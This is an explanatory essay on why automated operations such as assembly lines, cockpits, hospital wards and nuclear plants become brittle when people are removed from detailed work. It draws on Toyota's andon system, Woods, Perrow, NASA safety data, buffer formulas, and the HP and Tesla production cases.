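# Why automated operations become brittle when people are removed from the details

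## What does it mean for an automated operation to be brittle?

Machines or software carry out most of the steps in an automated operation, such as a factory line, a warehouse, a payment system or a power station. The operation is *brittle* if its performance collapses rapidly when events push it past the range it can handle. These events can be small. A *fault* is any small departure from normal working, such as a jam, a wrong reading or a bad record, and most operations produce faults all day. People who work close to the machines correct many of them before anyone else notices. Automation often removes those people, but many of the faults remain.

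Suppose a bracket arrives a few millimetres out of place on a Toyota assembly line. The worker who notices it pulls a cord. Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026) explains that a yellow light then shows the team leader where to go, while the line keeps moving to the end of the current work cycle, which leaves perhaps 5 to 30 seconds. If they straighten the bracket in that time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line keeps running. Otherwise, it stops at a fixed point between tasks. Stopping at any other moment would interrupt everyone else halfway through a job and could cause new mistakes, according to the Lean Enterprise Institute's *Andon*. Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012) describes a visit to a plant with about one team leader for every eight workers. Workers pulled the cords almost constantly, and the visitor saw the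 line stop once.

Correcting a fault where it arises, so that it causes no further fault or stop, is *absorption*.

On a line with nobody there, a sensor may well detect the problem with the same bracket, but no one is there to correct it. Machines have long been able to detect faults. Toyota's *Production System* describes "automation with a human touch", in which equipment senses its own abnormalities so that nobody has to stand and watch it. The website leanmanufacturing.online describes lines that companies leave to run alone through a lunch break or a night. The repair takes the same few seconds as on a staffed line, but one minor stop just after the operators leave will keep the line idle until they return. It may therefore produce almost nothing, even if it never breaks down and makes no defective parts.

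The attended line had *operation-level oversight*, in which people apply judgement to single steps, parts or cases as the work is done, rather than supervising the whole. It also had *slack*, which is spare time, stock, staff or capacity that lets someone handle a fault before it affects other work. The team leaders and the seconds before the fixed point are both slack. A *buffer* is slack in the form of stock held between two steps so that one can run while the other is stopped. Toyota's long lines have small buffers at their turns, holding no more than about ten minutes of work in total, which keep a stop in one segment from immediately halting the next.

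Without absorption or slack, one fault can lead to another. A door fitted over the crooked bracket will not close, and a robot further along jams against it. A *cascade* is a chain of faults in which an earlier fault causes each later one. The *spread ratio*, written λ, is the average number of further faults that one fault causes directly. If ten misplaced brackets directly cause five badly hung doors and no other faults, λ for misplaced brackets is 0.5.

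### Woods on the edge of the envelope

The definition of brittleness given above follows David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who studies how people handle surprises in hospitals, spaceflight and computing. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods argues that every system can cope with only a limited range of events. Its resources are finite and its surroundings keep changing, so sooner or later something will happen outside that range. A brittle system's performance drops suddenly at the edge of its range. Woods calls the opposite property *graceful extensibility*, the ability to stretch beyond the usual range when a surprise pushes the system to the edge. A hospital emergency room has it if, after a disaster with mass casualties, the staff can bring in new resources, change their priorities and keep treating patients.

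At the edge, an operation runs out of capacity to respond. It reaches *saturation* when all of that capacity is in use and new faults go unanswered. Woods therefore also defines brittleness, more practically, as too little graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation, which an organisation might measure before a collapse.

Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, distinguish three ways in which systems that normally adapt can break down.

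- **Decompensation** is the exhaustion of the capacity to respond while disturbances keep coming. Imagine a technician who can clear one jam every two minutes on a bank of machines. As jams become more frequent, output holds steady for a while, since the technician simply rests less. Once they arrive faster than one every two minutes, the queue grows without limit, and a manager who watches only output has had no warning.
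- **Working at cross-purposes** occurs when each group does what is sensible for itself and harms the whole. A full hospital ward protects its patients by delaying admissions, and the patients it does not admit fill the emergency department.
- **Getting stuck in outdated approaches** means relying on past success after conditions have changed. Woods's example is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, before which managers under schedule pressure discounted signs that the shuttle was operating well outside its limits. NASA had known for two decades that foam broke off the external tank at launch, as Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out, and it had never fully understood why.

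Woods also argues that systems are generally more brittle than the people in charge of them realise, because staff at every level anticipate bottlenecks and quietly fill gaps. Managers see the system running smoothly and conclude that they can cut the spare capacity that kept it that way. This is plausible but difficult to test, since the work staff do to prevent problems is hard to see. Woods's case studies show that the pattern occurs, but not how often.

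### Perrow on coupling and complexity

Woods describes what happens to a system at its limits. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, asked which systems a small fault is most likely to bring down. He started from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and his book *Normal Accidents* (1984) sorts systems along two dimensions.

One dimension is *tight coupling*, in which one step acts on the next with little time or stock in between. Ohio University's *Book Review* of Perrow's work lists four marks of it: the process cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order, only one route leads to the product, and there is little slack. The other dimension is *interactive complexity*, the potential for faults in different parts of a system to combine in ways that nobody planned for and that operators cannot see or understand in time. A system can have either property without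 the other. For example, a dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a research and development firm is complex but loosely coupled, so a failed experiment can be dealt with later. A nuclear plant has both properties, and the post office has almost neither. An assembly line is simple in Perrow's sense even when it is tightly coupled, because everyone can see where a stop started, however quickly it spreads.

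*Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) defines a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to play safe, but two or more failures interact unexpectedly because of complexity and set off a cascade because of coupling. Where complexity and coupling are both high, Perrow expected accidents no matter how hard people tried to prevent them.

The accident at Three Mile Island shows that an operation can be brittle even with trained people at the controls, because they can only handle faults they can see and understand. A leak of perhaps a cup of water probably produced the false signal that stopped two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but valves that maintenance staff had closed two days before blocked the water, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have revealed this. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and stuck. The light for that valve showed only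 that the control system had sent the command to close, so the operators believed it was shut. All four failures fell within thirteen seconds. The relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes, and the reactor lost about a third of its coolant. At one point the operators followed standard procedure and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water.

Perrow also argued that operators need to act promptly on their own judgement when interactions are unpredictable, but that tight coupling requires central control because each operator's action changes the situation of all the others. An organisation cannot fully satisfy both demands, so putting more people beside the machines is not a general solution for systems with both properties, which worried him most.

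Dulac and colleagues accept the two dimensions but think Perrow's conclusion is too pessimistic. They say he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy (duplicate parts and backup devices), and was right that it adds complexity, but designers can also loosen the coupling. Air traffic control is safe, they argue, because its designers divided the sky into sectors with limited contact and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Perrow himself favoured modular designs for similar reasons. He also excluded Chernobyl and Fukushima from his category and blamed management for both, so his claim that such accidents are inevitable covers fewer disasters than readers might expect from the book's fame. The two dimensions are still a good guide to where a small fault is likely to spread.

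*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), a study of automation in nuclear forces, describes slack as time, visibility and opportunity for human intervention, and argues that automation can reduce it while speeding events up to machine pace. Shared software adds the danger of *common-cause failure*, in which a single fault, such as one wrong rule, causes many failures at once. In 2007, a software error disabled navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications on eight F-22 fighter jets when they crossed the international date line.

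### Three positions for people

People's involvement in an automated operation varies. They may do or check each step, so that nothing proceeds without them, which military writers call being "in the loop". They may be "on the loop", supervising a system that acts by itself, with the power to intervene. Or they may be absent, for a night or permanently. Operation-level oversight requires people in the loop, so a supervisor who watches forty machines on a screen does not provide it, even with more authority than the people who check each step.

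A person can be in the loop without adding any judgement of their own. In 2003, operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft. Horowitz and colleagues recount that the operators held the final decision to fire but trusted incorrect signals from the automated radar. Supervisors must also take over in the hardest moments with the least practice, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation. An operation has a *manual fallback* if its supervisors can carry on the work by hand when the automation fails.

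### Failing less often and failing worse

Reliability in engineering, as Dulac and colleagues define it, is the probability that a component meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Brittleness concerns what happens when those conditions change, or after something has already gone wrong. An operation can become more reliable and more brittle at the same time.

Suppose a production line makes one part every six seconds and has a minor stop after every 150 parts. A worker beside it clears each stop in twenty seconds. In an eight-hour night the line stops about 31 times and loses about ten minutes. Engineers then improve the machinery until it stops only once in 10,000 parts on average, and the company sends the worker home. This improvement is realistic, since according to leanmanufacturing.online, high-speed machines typically run 100 to 200 cycles between stops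 before such work and more than 10,000 after it. If stops come at random, the improved line runs without a stop on about 62 nights in 100. On the other 38 it stands idle from the stop until morning, for more than four hours on average. Averaged over all nights, it loses close to 100 minutes a night, more than nine times as much as the old line lost with a worker beside it.

The new line is much more reliable than the old one, measured by the number of failures, but it is also more brittle. The company may still be right to prefer it, since 100 minutes of output can easily be worth less than a night's wages.

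A system can also fail when its parts are reliable. When the Mars Polar Lander deployed its legs during descent, the movement produced spurious signals that the software treated as a landing. The software shut off the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. Dulac and colleagues stress that the legs and the software both worked exactly as specified.

### The thesis in three parts

The case for keeping people in the details of automated work runs together three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

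1. People on the spot absorb many small faults.
2. Without those people, faults stop more work or spread further.
3. People should therefore stay at the level of detailed operations.

Counting faults and recording who corrected them would test the claim about absorption, but the test would have to allow for workplaces where people are present and keep quiet. Lean Blog cites a 2007 BBC report that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled their cords about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford plant in Dearborn, Michigan, with similar equipment, pulled theirs twice. The BBC attributed the gap to mistrust between workers and managers. Testing the claim about removal would require comparing the same operation with and without people, at the same rate of faults. Such comparisons are hard to find because companies that remove people usually improve the machines at the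 same time, as in the example above.

The recommendation does not follow even if both factual claims are true. Something other than a person might handle the faults. Yamafuji (2009), in *Unmanned Production Using Intelligent Robots*, found that automatic assembly lines still needed support staff to deal with problems such as badly fed parts. After visiting seven plants and running trials on a pilot line, he concluded that intelligent robots could replace those staff. An *AI agent*, an AI model that carries out many-step tasks by acting through software or machines, is a newer candidate for the same job. Larger buffers could also give a distant technician time to arrive. Redesign could remove the faults at their source, and leanmanufacturing.online reports that most companies that fail in their first attempts at unattended running eventually succeed by patiently tracing the causes of minor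 stops.

These substitutes introduce faults of their own. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke loose, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. People introduce faults too, and they have to be paid even when nothing goes wrong. Keeping them in detailed operations is justified only if they do better than a robot, a buffer or a redesigned machine at the same cost.

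## How many small faults do people on the spot absorb?

The best-known count of absorbed faults comes from airline cockpits. In *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook (2019), at NASA, combined two statistics that aviation specialists often quote: human error plays a part in 70% to 80% of aircraft accidents, and pilots manage a malfunction on 20% of normal flights. He called the calculation a thought experiment and wanted it to show how much safety managers miss when they study only errors.

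### The NASA estimate

Holbrook used Boeing's worldwide figures for jets from 2007 to 2016 and took the higher figure, 80%, for human error.

1. Jets made about 244 million departures and had 388 accidents, or one for every 629,000 flights.
2. If human error contributed to 80% of the accidents, it contributed to about 310.
3. The other 243,999,612 flights ended without an accident. If pilots managed a malfunction on 20% of them, they did so on about 48.8 million flights.
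4. Dividing 48.8 million by 310 gives roughly 157,000 flights with a successfully managed malfunction for every accident involving human error.

The result does not depend much on the 80% figure. If the share were 70%, human error would have contributed to about 272 accidents, and the ratio would rise to about 180,000.

In *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the magazine of the North American pilots' union ALPA, members of the NASA team again present the calculation as a thought exercise. But they also write that pilots intervened "to keep flights safe" more than 157,000 times for each such accident. The British pilots' union BALPA uses almost the same words and adds that the true rate is probably far higher, since the figure covers only malfunctions. Both unions use the number to argue against flying with fewer pilots, and both treat every flight with a managed malfunction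 as one that pilots had to keep safe.

### What the observers counted

The 20% comes from the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a panel of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots that reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration. The group had summaries of 9,155 normal flights around the world from Line Operations Safety Audits, in which trained observers watch crews at work and record what they have to deal with. On 20% of these flights, the observers noted an aircraft malfunction as a *threat*, which the group defines as something that can make a flight more complex and might reduce its safety margins.

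This is weaker than saying that pilots intervened. A broken cabin gauge might count as a threat if the crew had to bear it in mind, even if nobody touched a control. Yet *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) cites the working group for malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention" on 20% of flights. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) stays closer to the original, calling them threats to the management of the flight path. The working group does say that pilots regularly handle malfunctions that need action, usually with a checklist, but it doesn't say how often. The share of flights is probably below 20%, by an unknown amount.

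The malfunctions that crews handle also vary widely in seriousness. Most have a checklist. An extreme exception occurred near Perth in 2005, when the flight computers of a Boeing 777 used readings from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. The aircraft's documents gave the crew no specific instructions for the upset that followed.

### How many accidents did the pilots avert?

Most malfunctions would not have caused an accident even if the pilots had ignored them, so the number of accidents averted is much smaller than 48.8 million. If one ignored malfunction in a thousand would have ended in an accident, the pilots averted 157 accidents for each one to which human error contributed. At one in ten thousand, they averted about 16. At one in 157,000, they averted as many accidents as human error contributed to.

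Nobody has measured this fraction. Measuring it would require letting malfunctions run their course, presumably in a simulator. It is very likely above the break-even point, because with no one responding to an airliner's faults, no one would work through a checklist or decide to land early. This suggests that pilots prevent more accidents than they contribute to, but we don't know whether they prevent twice as many or a thousand times as many.

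The working group's accident data do not settle the matter either. Malfunctions were a factor in 15% of the 26 accidents the group reviewed, which is no higher than their frequency on normal flights. So with a crew aboard, an ordinary malfunction does not seem to make an accident much more likely. That could be because crews handle malfunctions well or because most malfunctions are trivial, and both are probably true. The sample is also small, and the group chose accidents relevant to automation and flight path control.

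The ratio also compares unlike things. It counts every flight with a managed malfunction, however minor, as a success, but counts errors as failures only if they contributed to an accident. This leaves out all the mistakes on flights that landed safely, many of which the same observers recorded. A fair ratio would compare corrections with mistakes on normal flights, or accidents averted with accidents caused, but Holbrook's figures are not enough to calculate either.

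BALPA is right that the 20% leaves out much other work. The observers recorded bad weather as a threat on almost 60% of flights, and only one flight in ten exactly followed the plan the crew had entered into the flight computer at the start. But a change of route is not necessarily a fault, so these numbers cannot simply be added to the count of absorbed faults. The cockpit data support the more modest claim that crews meet malfunctions on about one flight in five and nearly always carry on to a safe landing.

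### Hospital wards and control towers

Hospitals offer a more direct measure, because several people handle each prescription and researchers can see where someone stopped a wrong one. *Incidence of Adverse Drug Events and Potential Adverse Drug Events* (Bates and colleagues, 1995) covered 4,031 adult admissions to 11 medical and surgical units in two American hospitals over six months. Researchers prompted nurses and pharmacists to report incidents, and nurse investigators read every patient's chart daily. The study found 247 injuries from drugs and another 194 incidents that could have caused one. Staff intercepted 48% of the errors doctors made when ordering drugs, but none of the errors nurses made when giving them.

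The difference probably arises because a pharmacist and then a nurse see each order and may question it, whereas nobody checks what the nurse gives the patient. It probably has little to do with how careful doctors and nurses are. Catching an error therefore depends on a second person seeing the work before it takes effect. The study's data could not include corrections that left no trace, such as a nurse querying a dose in the corridor before the doctor had written it down. The study also predates most computerised prescribing, which now catches some of the same errors, so the 48% is not a current rate.

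The best count for a control room among the NASA studies comes from airport towers, where controllers direct aircraft on and around the runways. Holbrook and colleagues questioned 12 controllers with an average of 33 years' experience. Ten estimated they adapted to some disturbance at least once every session at their position, and a controller works several sessions in a shift. Nine said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions not specified in the written rules, and seven of these said they did so at least once a day.

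A dozen veteran controllers made these estimates from memory. They had just heard a presentation on resilience, the subject of the questions, which may well have encouraged them to see it in their own work. Nobody observed the controllers or checked what would have happened if they had done nothing. The survey does show that experienced controllers regard such adjustments as routine, which may help explain why so few are recorded.

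### Why the records miss this work

People who adapt to a disturbance often see no reason to report it. The operators Holbrook and colleagues interviewed saw adapting as just part of the job. In one example, pilots who hit a bird announced it on the shared radio frequency. The crew behind could then watch for birds, and the tower could warn others. The announcement was extra work for the pilots and did nothing for their own aircraft. If nobody else hit a bird, there would be no second incident to record.

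The forms and databases have the same bias. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives nearly 2,000 new reports a week. It has detailed codes for errors and anomalies but only four for helpful actions by controllers, including "provided assistance" and "separated traffic". Line Operations Safety Audits record good work mostly as free text, which is slow to analyse. They also focus on how crews respond to threats and errors, so they tend to miss what pilots do to prevent them.

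Machine data can reveal some of the faults that people absorb. Holbrook and colleagues studied 1,000 flights, half of which had exceeded a speed limit at 1,000 feet, and used an algorithm to identify the conditions that usually came before the excess speed. They then searched the uneventful flights for the same conditions and found some in which the pilot had changed the selected speed or slowed the descent in time. An ordinary safety review would have passed over these flights because nothing went wrong on them. The recordings could not show what the pilots had noticed or why they acted.

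Written procedures are also a poor guide to what people do. Researchers in the same NASA programme compared more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports with the published arrival routes, which specify a path and a series of altitudes. Only 12.4% of flights stayed within a mile of the path and 300 feet of the altitudes throughout. Storms and instructions from controllers may account for many of the deviations, but we cannot tell from the tracks alone which were sensible. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that crews sometimes deviate from standard procedures because the procedure does not fit the situation, because there is no time to complete it, or because skipping it has never seemed to do any harm.

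Airlines generally tell pilots to abandon an approach if the aircraft is not stable by a certain height, yet crews in the audit data did so in only 3% of unstable approaches. In 87% they landed within all limits, and in the other 10% they landed safely but exceeded some limit, for example by touching down slightly long. Of those who did abandon the approach, 98% exceeded a limit while doing so. The crews who landed may have judged the risks correctly, but they may also have learned from many good outcomes to accept a risk that will eventually cause an accident.

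A company that plans its automation from incident reports will see the errors that people make and few of those that they correct. If it relies on the procedures, it will build a machine for a job that nobody does in quite that way. In aviation, some corrections are part of the design, so removing the pilot leaves faults uncorrected. The working group notes that flight computers contain some incorrect holding patterns (the loops that aircraft fly while waiting to land) and that pilots are expected to check them. Regulators sometimes approve less precise equipment on the assumption that a pilot will make up the difference.

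Accident statistics would be slow to reveal the mistake. In a system with one fatal accident per ten million operations, a change in safety can take up to six years to show, and many other things will have changed by then. In *Resilience is a Verb*, Woods argues that organisations rationalise dismissing this kind of work by claiming that faults are rare, the record is improving, and people respond badly only when they break the rules. The cockpit data give his view some support. Malfunctions occur on a fifth of flights, and most arrivals deviate from the published route without incident.

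### Faults that people introduce

The same sources show that people also cause many faults. Pilots' manual handling errors were a factor in over 60% of the accidents the working group reviewed, and in roughly a quarter, pilots had trusted the automation too much. In the hospital study, 56% of the errors behind preventable injuries arose when doctors ordered drugs and 34% when staff gave them.

One person's correction can cause another person's error. The working group found that controllers usually change a flight's instructions for good reasons, but that a late change adds to the crew's work and can lead them to enter the wrong route. That change would count as a success in a tally of the controller's adjustments, even though the pilots' incident report would record an error.

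Figures like these have persuaded some designers that operations are safest without people. Uber's 2016 plan for air taxis cited pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators would want full autonomy as quickly as possible. In *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, Holbrook and Null (2023) object that a design meant to protect a system from people's errors can also remove their ability to intervene.

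A made-up example shows why the statistic cannot support Uber's conclusion. An operation's machines produce 1,000 faults a year, each of which will cause an accident unless someone corrects it. The staff correct 990 and miss ten. Their own mistakes cause another 40 accidents, so human error is responsible for 40 accidents out of 50, or 80%. If the company removes the staff and changes nothing else, those 40 accidents disappear, but all 1,000 faults go uncorrected and the total rises twentyfold. Even a replacement that caused no accidents of its own would have to correct more than 95% of the faults to do better than the staff.

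With different numbers, removing the staff would make the operation safer. If the machines produced only 20 such faults a year and the staff corrected half of them, human error would still account for 80% of the accidents, but removing the staff would reduce the total from 50 to 20. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how many faults the staff correct, which accident reports don't record.

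In *Rethinking Crew Error*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, Dismukes argues that even safety experts misread the statistic. He agrees that accidents would fall dramatically if pilots never made mistakes, but questions whether anyone can reasonably expect that. The same standard should apply to whatever replaces pilots, because a comparison between real pilots and a machine that never fails will always favour the machine.

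Accident counts also leave out what people achieve after something has gone badly wrong. Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, examined 14 accidents in which the crew prevented a worse outcome. Because they chose only such cases, the study cannot show how often crews succeed. In some, the crew had to find a solution by trial and error because no procedure covered the damage.

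In a similar case, US Airways Flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of birds in 2009, and the captain landed it on the Hudson River. The flight is counted as an accident in the statistics, although American investigators concluded that landing there gave the people aboard the best chance of survival. The investigators also credited the aircraft's automatic protection against flying at too steep an angle to the air.

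## Why can one stopped step halt a whole line?

An engineer can calculate the losses from uncorrected faults on a production line. The calculation is simplest when the line has no buffers, so each station hands its part straight to the next. If one station stops, all the others have to wait for it.

### The output of a line without buffers

Suppose such a line runs for *U* minutes in total, leaving out the time it stands still. One of its stations stops after every *F* minutes of running, on average, and each stop takes *R* minutes to clear. That station stops *U*/*F* times and holds up the line for *U* × *R*/*F* minutes. Adding up these delays for all the stations gives the time lost. The line's *efficiency*, the share of the total time in which it runs, is then:

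efficiency = 1 ÷ (1 + the sum of *R*/*F* over all stations)

In *Manufacturing Systems Analysis Lectures 6-9*, Gershwin (2010) derives the formula in much the same way for engineering students at MIT and credits it to John Buzacott. *Performance evaluation of a production line operated under an echelon buffer policy* (2019) places Buzacott's 1967 and 1971 papers among the earliest in English on how stock between machines affects output.

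If each station on a 50-station line has a minor fault after every 200 minutes of running, and each fault takes ten minutes to clear, then each station contributes 10/200, or 0.05, to the sum. All 50 contribute 2.5, so the efficiency is 1 ÷ (1 + 2.5), or 29%. Each station would run 95% of the time on its own, but with 50 of them, the line stops for ten minutes after every four minutes of running.

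If people beside the stations resolve 90% of the faults before the line has to stop, the line stops only after every 40 minutes of running, the sum falls to 0.25, and the efficiency rises to 80%. Output nearly triples, although the machines go wrong just as often. The efficiency would be 44% if those people resolved only half the faults, and 98% if they resolved 99%.

The formula depends only on the ratio of repair time to running time, so quicker repairs help as much as fewer stops. If someone clears each fault in one minute instead of ten, efficiency also rises to 80%, even though every fault still stops the line.

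The attendants who achieve this would look idle. At 80% efficiency, a fault arises somewhere on the line about every five minutes. Each of the ten attendants covers five stations, and so meets a fault about every 50 minutes. If most corrections take half a minute and an occasional stop takes ten minutes, each attendant spends about 3% of the shift on faults. A manager who measured how busy they were might replace them with one roaming technician, who would have time for all the work. But the technician would often arrive after the line had stopped, and efficiency would fall back towards 29%.

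The formula makes some generous assumptions. Gershwin lists several, including an unlimited number of repairers, no defective parts and machines that can fail only while they are working. If idle machines could fail as well, the line would run only when all 50 stations happened to be up at once, which is about 9% of the time. (Gershwin gives the formula for this case too, but his slide has the comparison the wrong way round.)

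### What buffers recover

According to Gershwin, a disruption spreads instantly when a line has no buffers. It spreads after a delay when the buffers are finite, and not at all when they are infinite. The delay ends when downstream stations run out of parts (*starvation*) or upstream stations run out of room for finished ones (*blockage*).

With unlimited buffers between all the stations, the example line would run at the rate of its slowest station, or 95%. Nine large buffers could achieve much of this gain by dividing the line into ten groups of five stations. Each group has a sum of 0.25 and runs 80% of the time alone, so the whole line would reach 80% if the groups never had to wait for one another. That is the same gain as having people resolve 90% of the faults. Real buffers would achieve somewhat less, and engineers have to simulate the line or use approximations to estimate how much,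 because there is no simple formula.

Buffers also work much better against short stops than long ones. Without buffers, a line loses as much output to a ten-minute stop every 200 minutes as to a 200-minute stop every 4,000 minutes. With half an hour of stock beside the station that stops, its neighbours would lose little time to the ten-minute stops but would still stand idle for most of a 200-minute one. When a company removes people from a line, and so exchanges frequent short stops for rare long ones, its existing buffers protect it less.

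Buffers also cost money. Gershwin counts the stock itself, the floor space, the equipment to move parts in and out, and the longer time each part spends in the factory, and *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) gives a similar list. In *Manufacturing Systems Overview* (Gershwin, 2018), he says that parts often spend 10 to 100 times as long waiting in a factory as they spend in operations. Stock can also hide faults. In *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?*, Miller argues that factories should sometimes run with very little stock so that unreliable machines become "temporarily ugly enough" for someone to fix them.

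Gershwin's overview describes how Hewlett-Packard nearly built an automated line that would have made fewer printers than its workers were making by hand. In 1993 the company could sell every ink-jet printer it made. It could assemble 200,000 a month by hand and wanted 300,000, so it invested $25 million in an automated system with 100 steps and essentially no buffers. Its engineers estimated that each machine would be about 99% efficient and that the system would make 370,000 printers a month. When the first two machines arrived, they were less efficient than that, and operations often took longer than the planned nine seconds. The data suggested that the system would make only about 125,000 printers a month.

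Small errors in estimating each machine's efficiency matter a great deal over 100 steps. By the zero-buffer formula, a line of 100 machines would run about half the time if each machine were 99% efficient, and about a third of the time if each were 98% efficient.

Hewlett-Packard considered adding workers or redesigning the machines, but neither was feasible. A visiting researcher suggested small buffers instead, and the company added enough space to hold about 30 minutes of material, a small multiple of the average repair time. This cost about $1.4 million and raised capacity to more than 250,000 a month, which was twice the capacity estimated from the data but still short of the original target. The case is good evidence that buffers can replace some of the people who would otherwise keep a line going.

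### Toyota's cord, step by step

Toyota uses both remedies. Its team leaders resolve most problems before the line stops, and small buffers limit the damage when they don't.

1. A machine or a worker detects something wrong. Toyota's word for building this ability into the work is *jidoka*. The idea goes back to Sakichi Toyoda's automatic loom, which stopped itself when a thread broke and so did not go on weaving bad cloth.
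2. The worker pulls a cord, and a lamp with the station's number lights up on a board called an *andon*. Sensors on automated machines can light the board too, as Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) points out. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026) traces the first andon to a line that machined engine parts.
3. The team leader walks to the station. AllAboutLean, a website on manufacturing, puts the distance at no more than about 50 feet and the walk at about fifteen seconds, out of the one or two minutes between cars.
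4. In the seconds that remain, the leader has to judge whether the problem can be solved before the line reaches the fixed point. A leader who is late or unsure does not need to do anything to stop the line, so an unresolved fault does not pass to the next station by default.
5. If the line stops, workers at nearby stations are free to come and help. An alarm sounds before the restart, because everyone has to get back into step. Lean Blog compares this to cars moving off one by one when a traffic light turns green.
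6. Afterwards, the leader looks for the cause and tries to remove it.

The leader has to be nearby and free, which is expensive. According to AllAboutLean, Toyota has one leader for every four or five operators, while the visitor to the Takaota plant saw about one for every eight. Leaders make up between a ninth and a fifth of the people on the line. In many Western plants, according to AllAboutLean, the first person to respond covers 20 to 30 operators or more and has other duties. Operators soon learn that nobody will come, so they pass the problem to the next station.

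This may help explain why workers at Ford's Dearborn plant pulled their cords only twice a week. Jeff Liker, who has written several books about Toyota, told Lean Blog that Ford had created a similar team leader role there. Ford's finance department then said it would compare Dearborn with a plant without team leaders and might eliminate the role if it did not prove its value. Liker thinks the role would have worked with more time, but admits he cannot prove it.

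Removing the cause of a stop probably matters as much as responding quickly. According to AllAboutLean, the line in a new Toyota plant probably stops more than it runs in the first weeks. It reaches Toyota's usual efficiency within a few months because staff keep removing the causes of the stops. If leaders only corrected each fault as it occurred, the number of faults would stay the same.

### How many pulls stop the line?

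Toyota's Kentucky plant once reported on its website that workers pulled the cord about 5,000 times a day, according to Miller. That is 2.5 pulls for each of the 2,000 cars it built a day. The BBC reported 2,000 pulls a week at the same plant, less than a tenth as many. The two counts may come from different years or cover different parts of the plant.

There seems to be no published count of the stops. Miller says he does not know the number, and the website said only that the line stops if the leader cannot solve the problem in time. We can roughly estimate it from the plant's output. At 55 seconds per car, 2,000 cars take about 31 hours of line time (the plant must have more than one line). If each of the 5,000 pulls had stopped a line for half a minute, the stops alone would have taken 42 hours.

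Gemba Academy, a training company, described a visit to Toyota's Kyushu plant, where the efficiency goal was 97% and one line had reached 98% of its planned output. If stops took up 2% to 3% of the Kentucky plant's time, they totaled between 37 and 55 minutes a day. If each stop lasted a minute, about one pull in a hundred would stop the line. This estimate combines figures from two plants, and Toyota's production plan may already allow for some stops, so the true figure could easily be several in a hundred. Even then, leaders would be resolving the great majority of problems in time.

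### Why minor stops keep people in factories

Lean Blog describes a hospital whose version of the cord sends a message to an email inbox or to a telephone that sometimes goes to voicemail. An unattended line has much the same problem at night, so its repair time depends on how long it takes someone to return.

The line that ran alone at night in the earlier example stopped about once every 1,000 minutes. A line of 50 stations that each stopped that often, with no buffers between them, would stop every 20 minutes of running time on average. The line would run 91% of the time if a technician on site cleared each stop in two minutes, but 25% of the time if the technician had to come from home and took an hour.

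Making the machines reliable enough to run without the technician is much harder than it may sound. A single machine must average about three days between stops to have a 90% chance of getting through an eight-hour night. For a line of 50 to have the same chance, each station must average about 158 days. A part that feeds badly once in a few thousand cycles might hardly matter when an operator is standing beside the machine, but it makes a long unattended line impossible.

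Minor stops are hard to eliminate because they have many causes. A slightly bent part, dust on a sensor or a label that sticks to its roll may stop even a machine that works well. Each cause may be rare. Like the pilots and controllers described earlier, operators who clear a jam in ten seconds often leave no record for an engineer to study.

### Tesla's Model 3

A few difficult steps slowed Tesla's early production of the Model 3, its first mass-market car. The company planned to build 5,000 a week by the end of 2017 on lines with unusually many robots. In the last three months of that year, it built 2,425 in total.

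The first serious bottleneck was on an automated line in Nevada that assembled battery modules. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors in November 2017 that one zone of that line was causing most of the trouble and that Tesla had to redo much of its equipment and software. The car factory in California could not make up for the missing batteries, no matter how well its machines worked.

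Musk told CBS in April 2018 that Tesla had removed a complex network of conveyor belts from its California factory because it did not work. In another case, a robot had trouble picking up fibreglass mats and placing them on the battery pack. When engineers found that the car did not need the mats, Tesla dropped the mats and the step. Musk wrote on Twitter that month that "humans are underrated" and that excessive automation had been his mistake.

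Tesla made 5,031 Model 3s in the last week of June 2018, about a fifth of them on an extra assembly line under a large tent, where people did more of the work. Tesla also replaced equipment, simplified the car and added capacity in those months, so this doesn't prove the common claim that the workers saved the Model 3. Removing a step that often stops is as useful as having someone stand beside it. The history is therefore better evidence for the zero-buffer formula than for the value of any particular group of workers.

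### Factories that run unattended

Some factories run without anyone on the production floor. The best-known belongs to FANUC, a Japanese company that makes robots and machine tools. Since the early 2000s its robots have built other robots there, reportedly for as long as 30 days without supervision. In 2003 one of its vice-presidents said the company turned off the heating and air conditioning as well as the lights.

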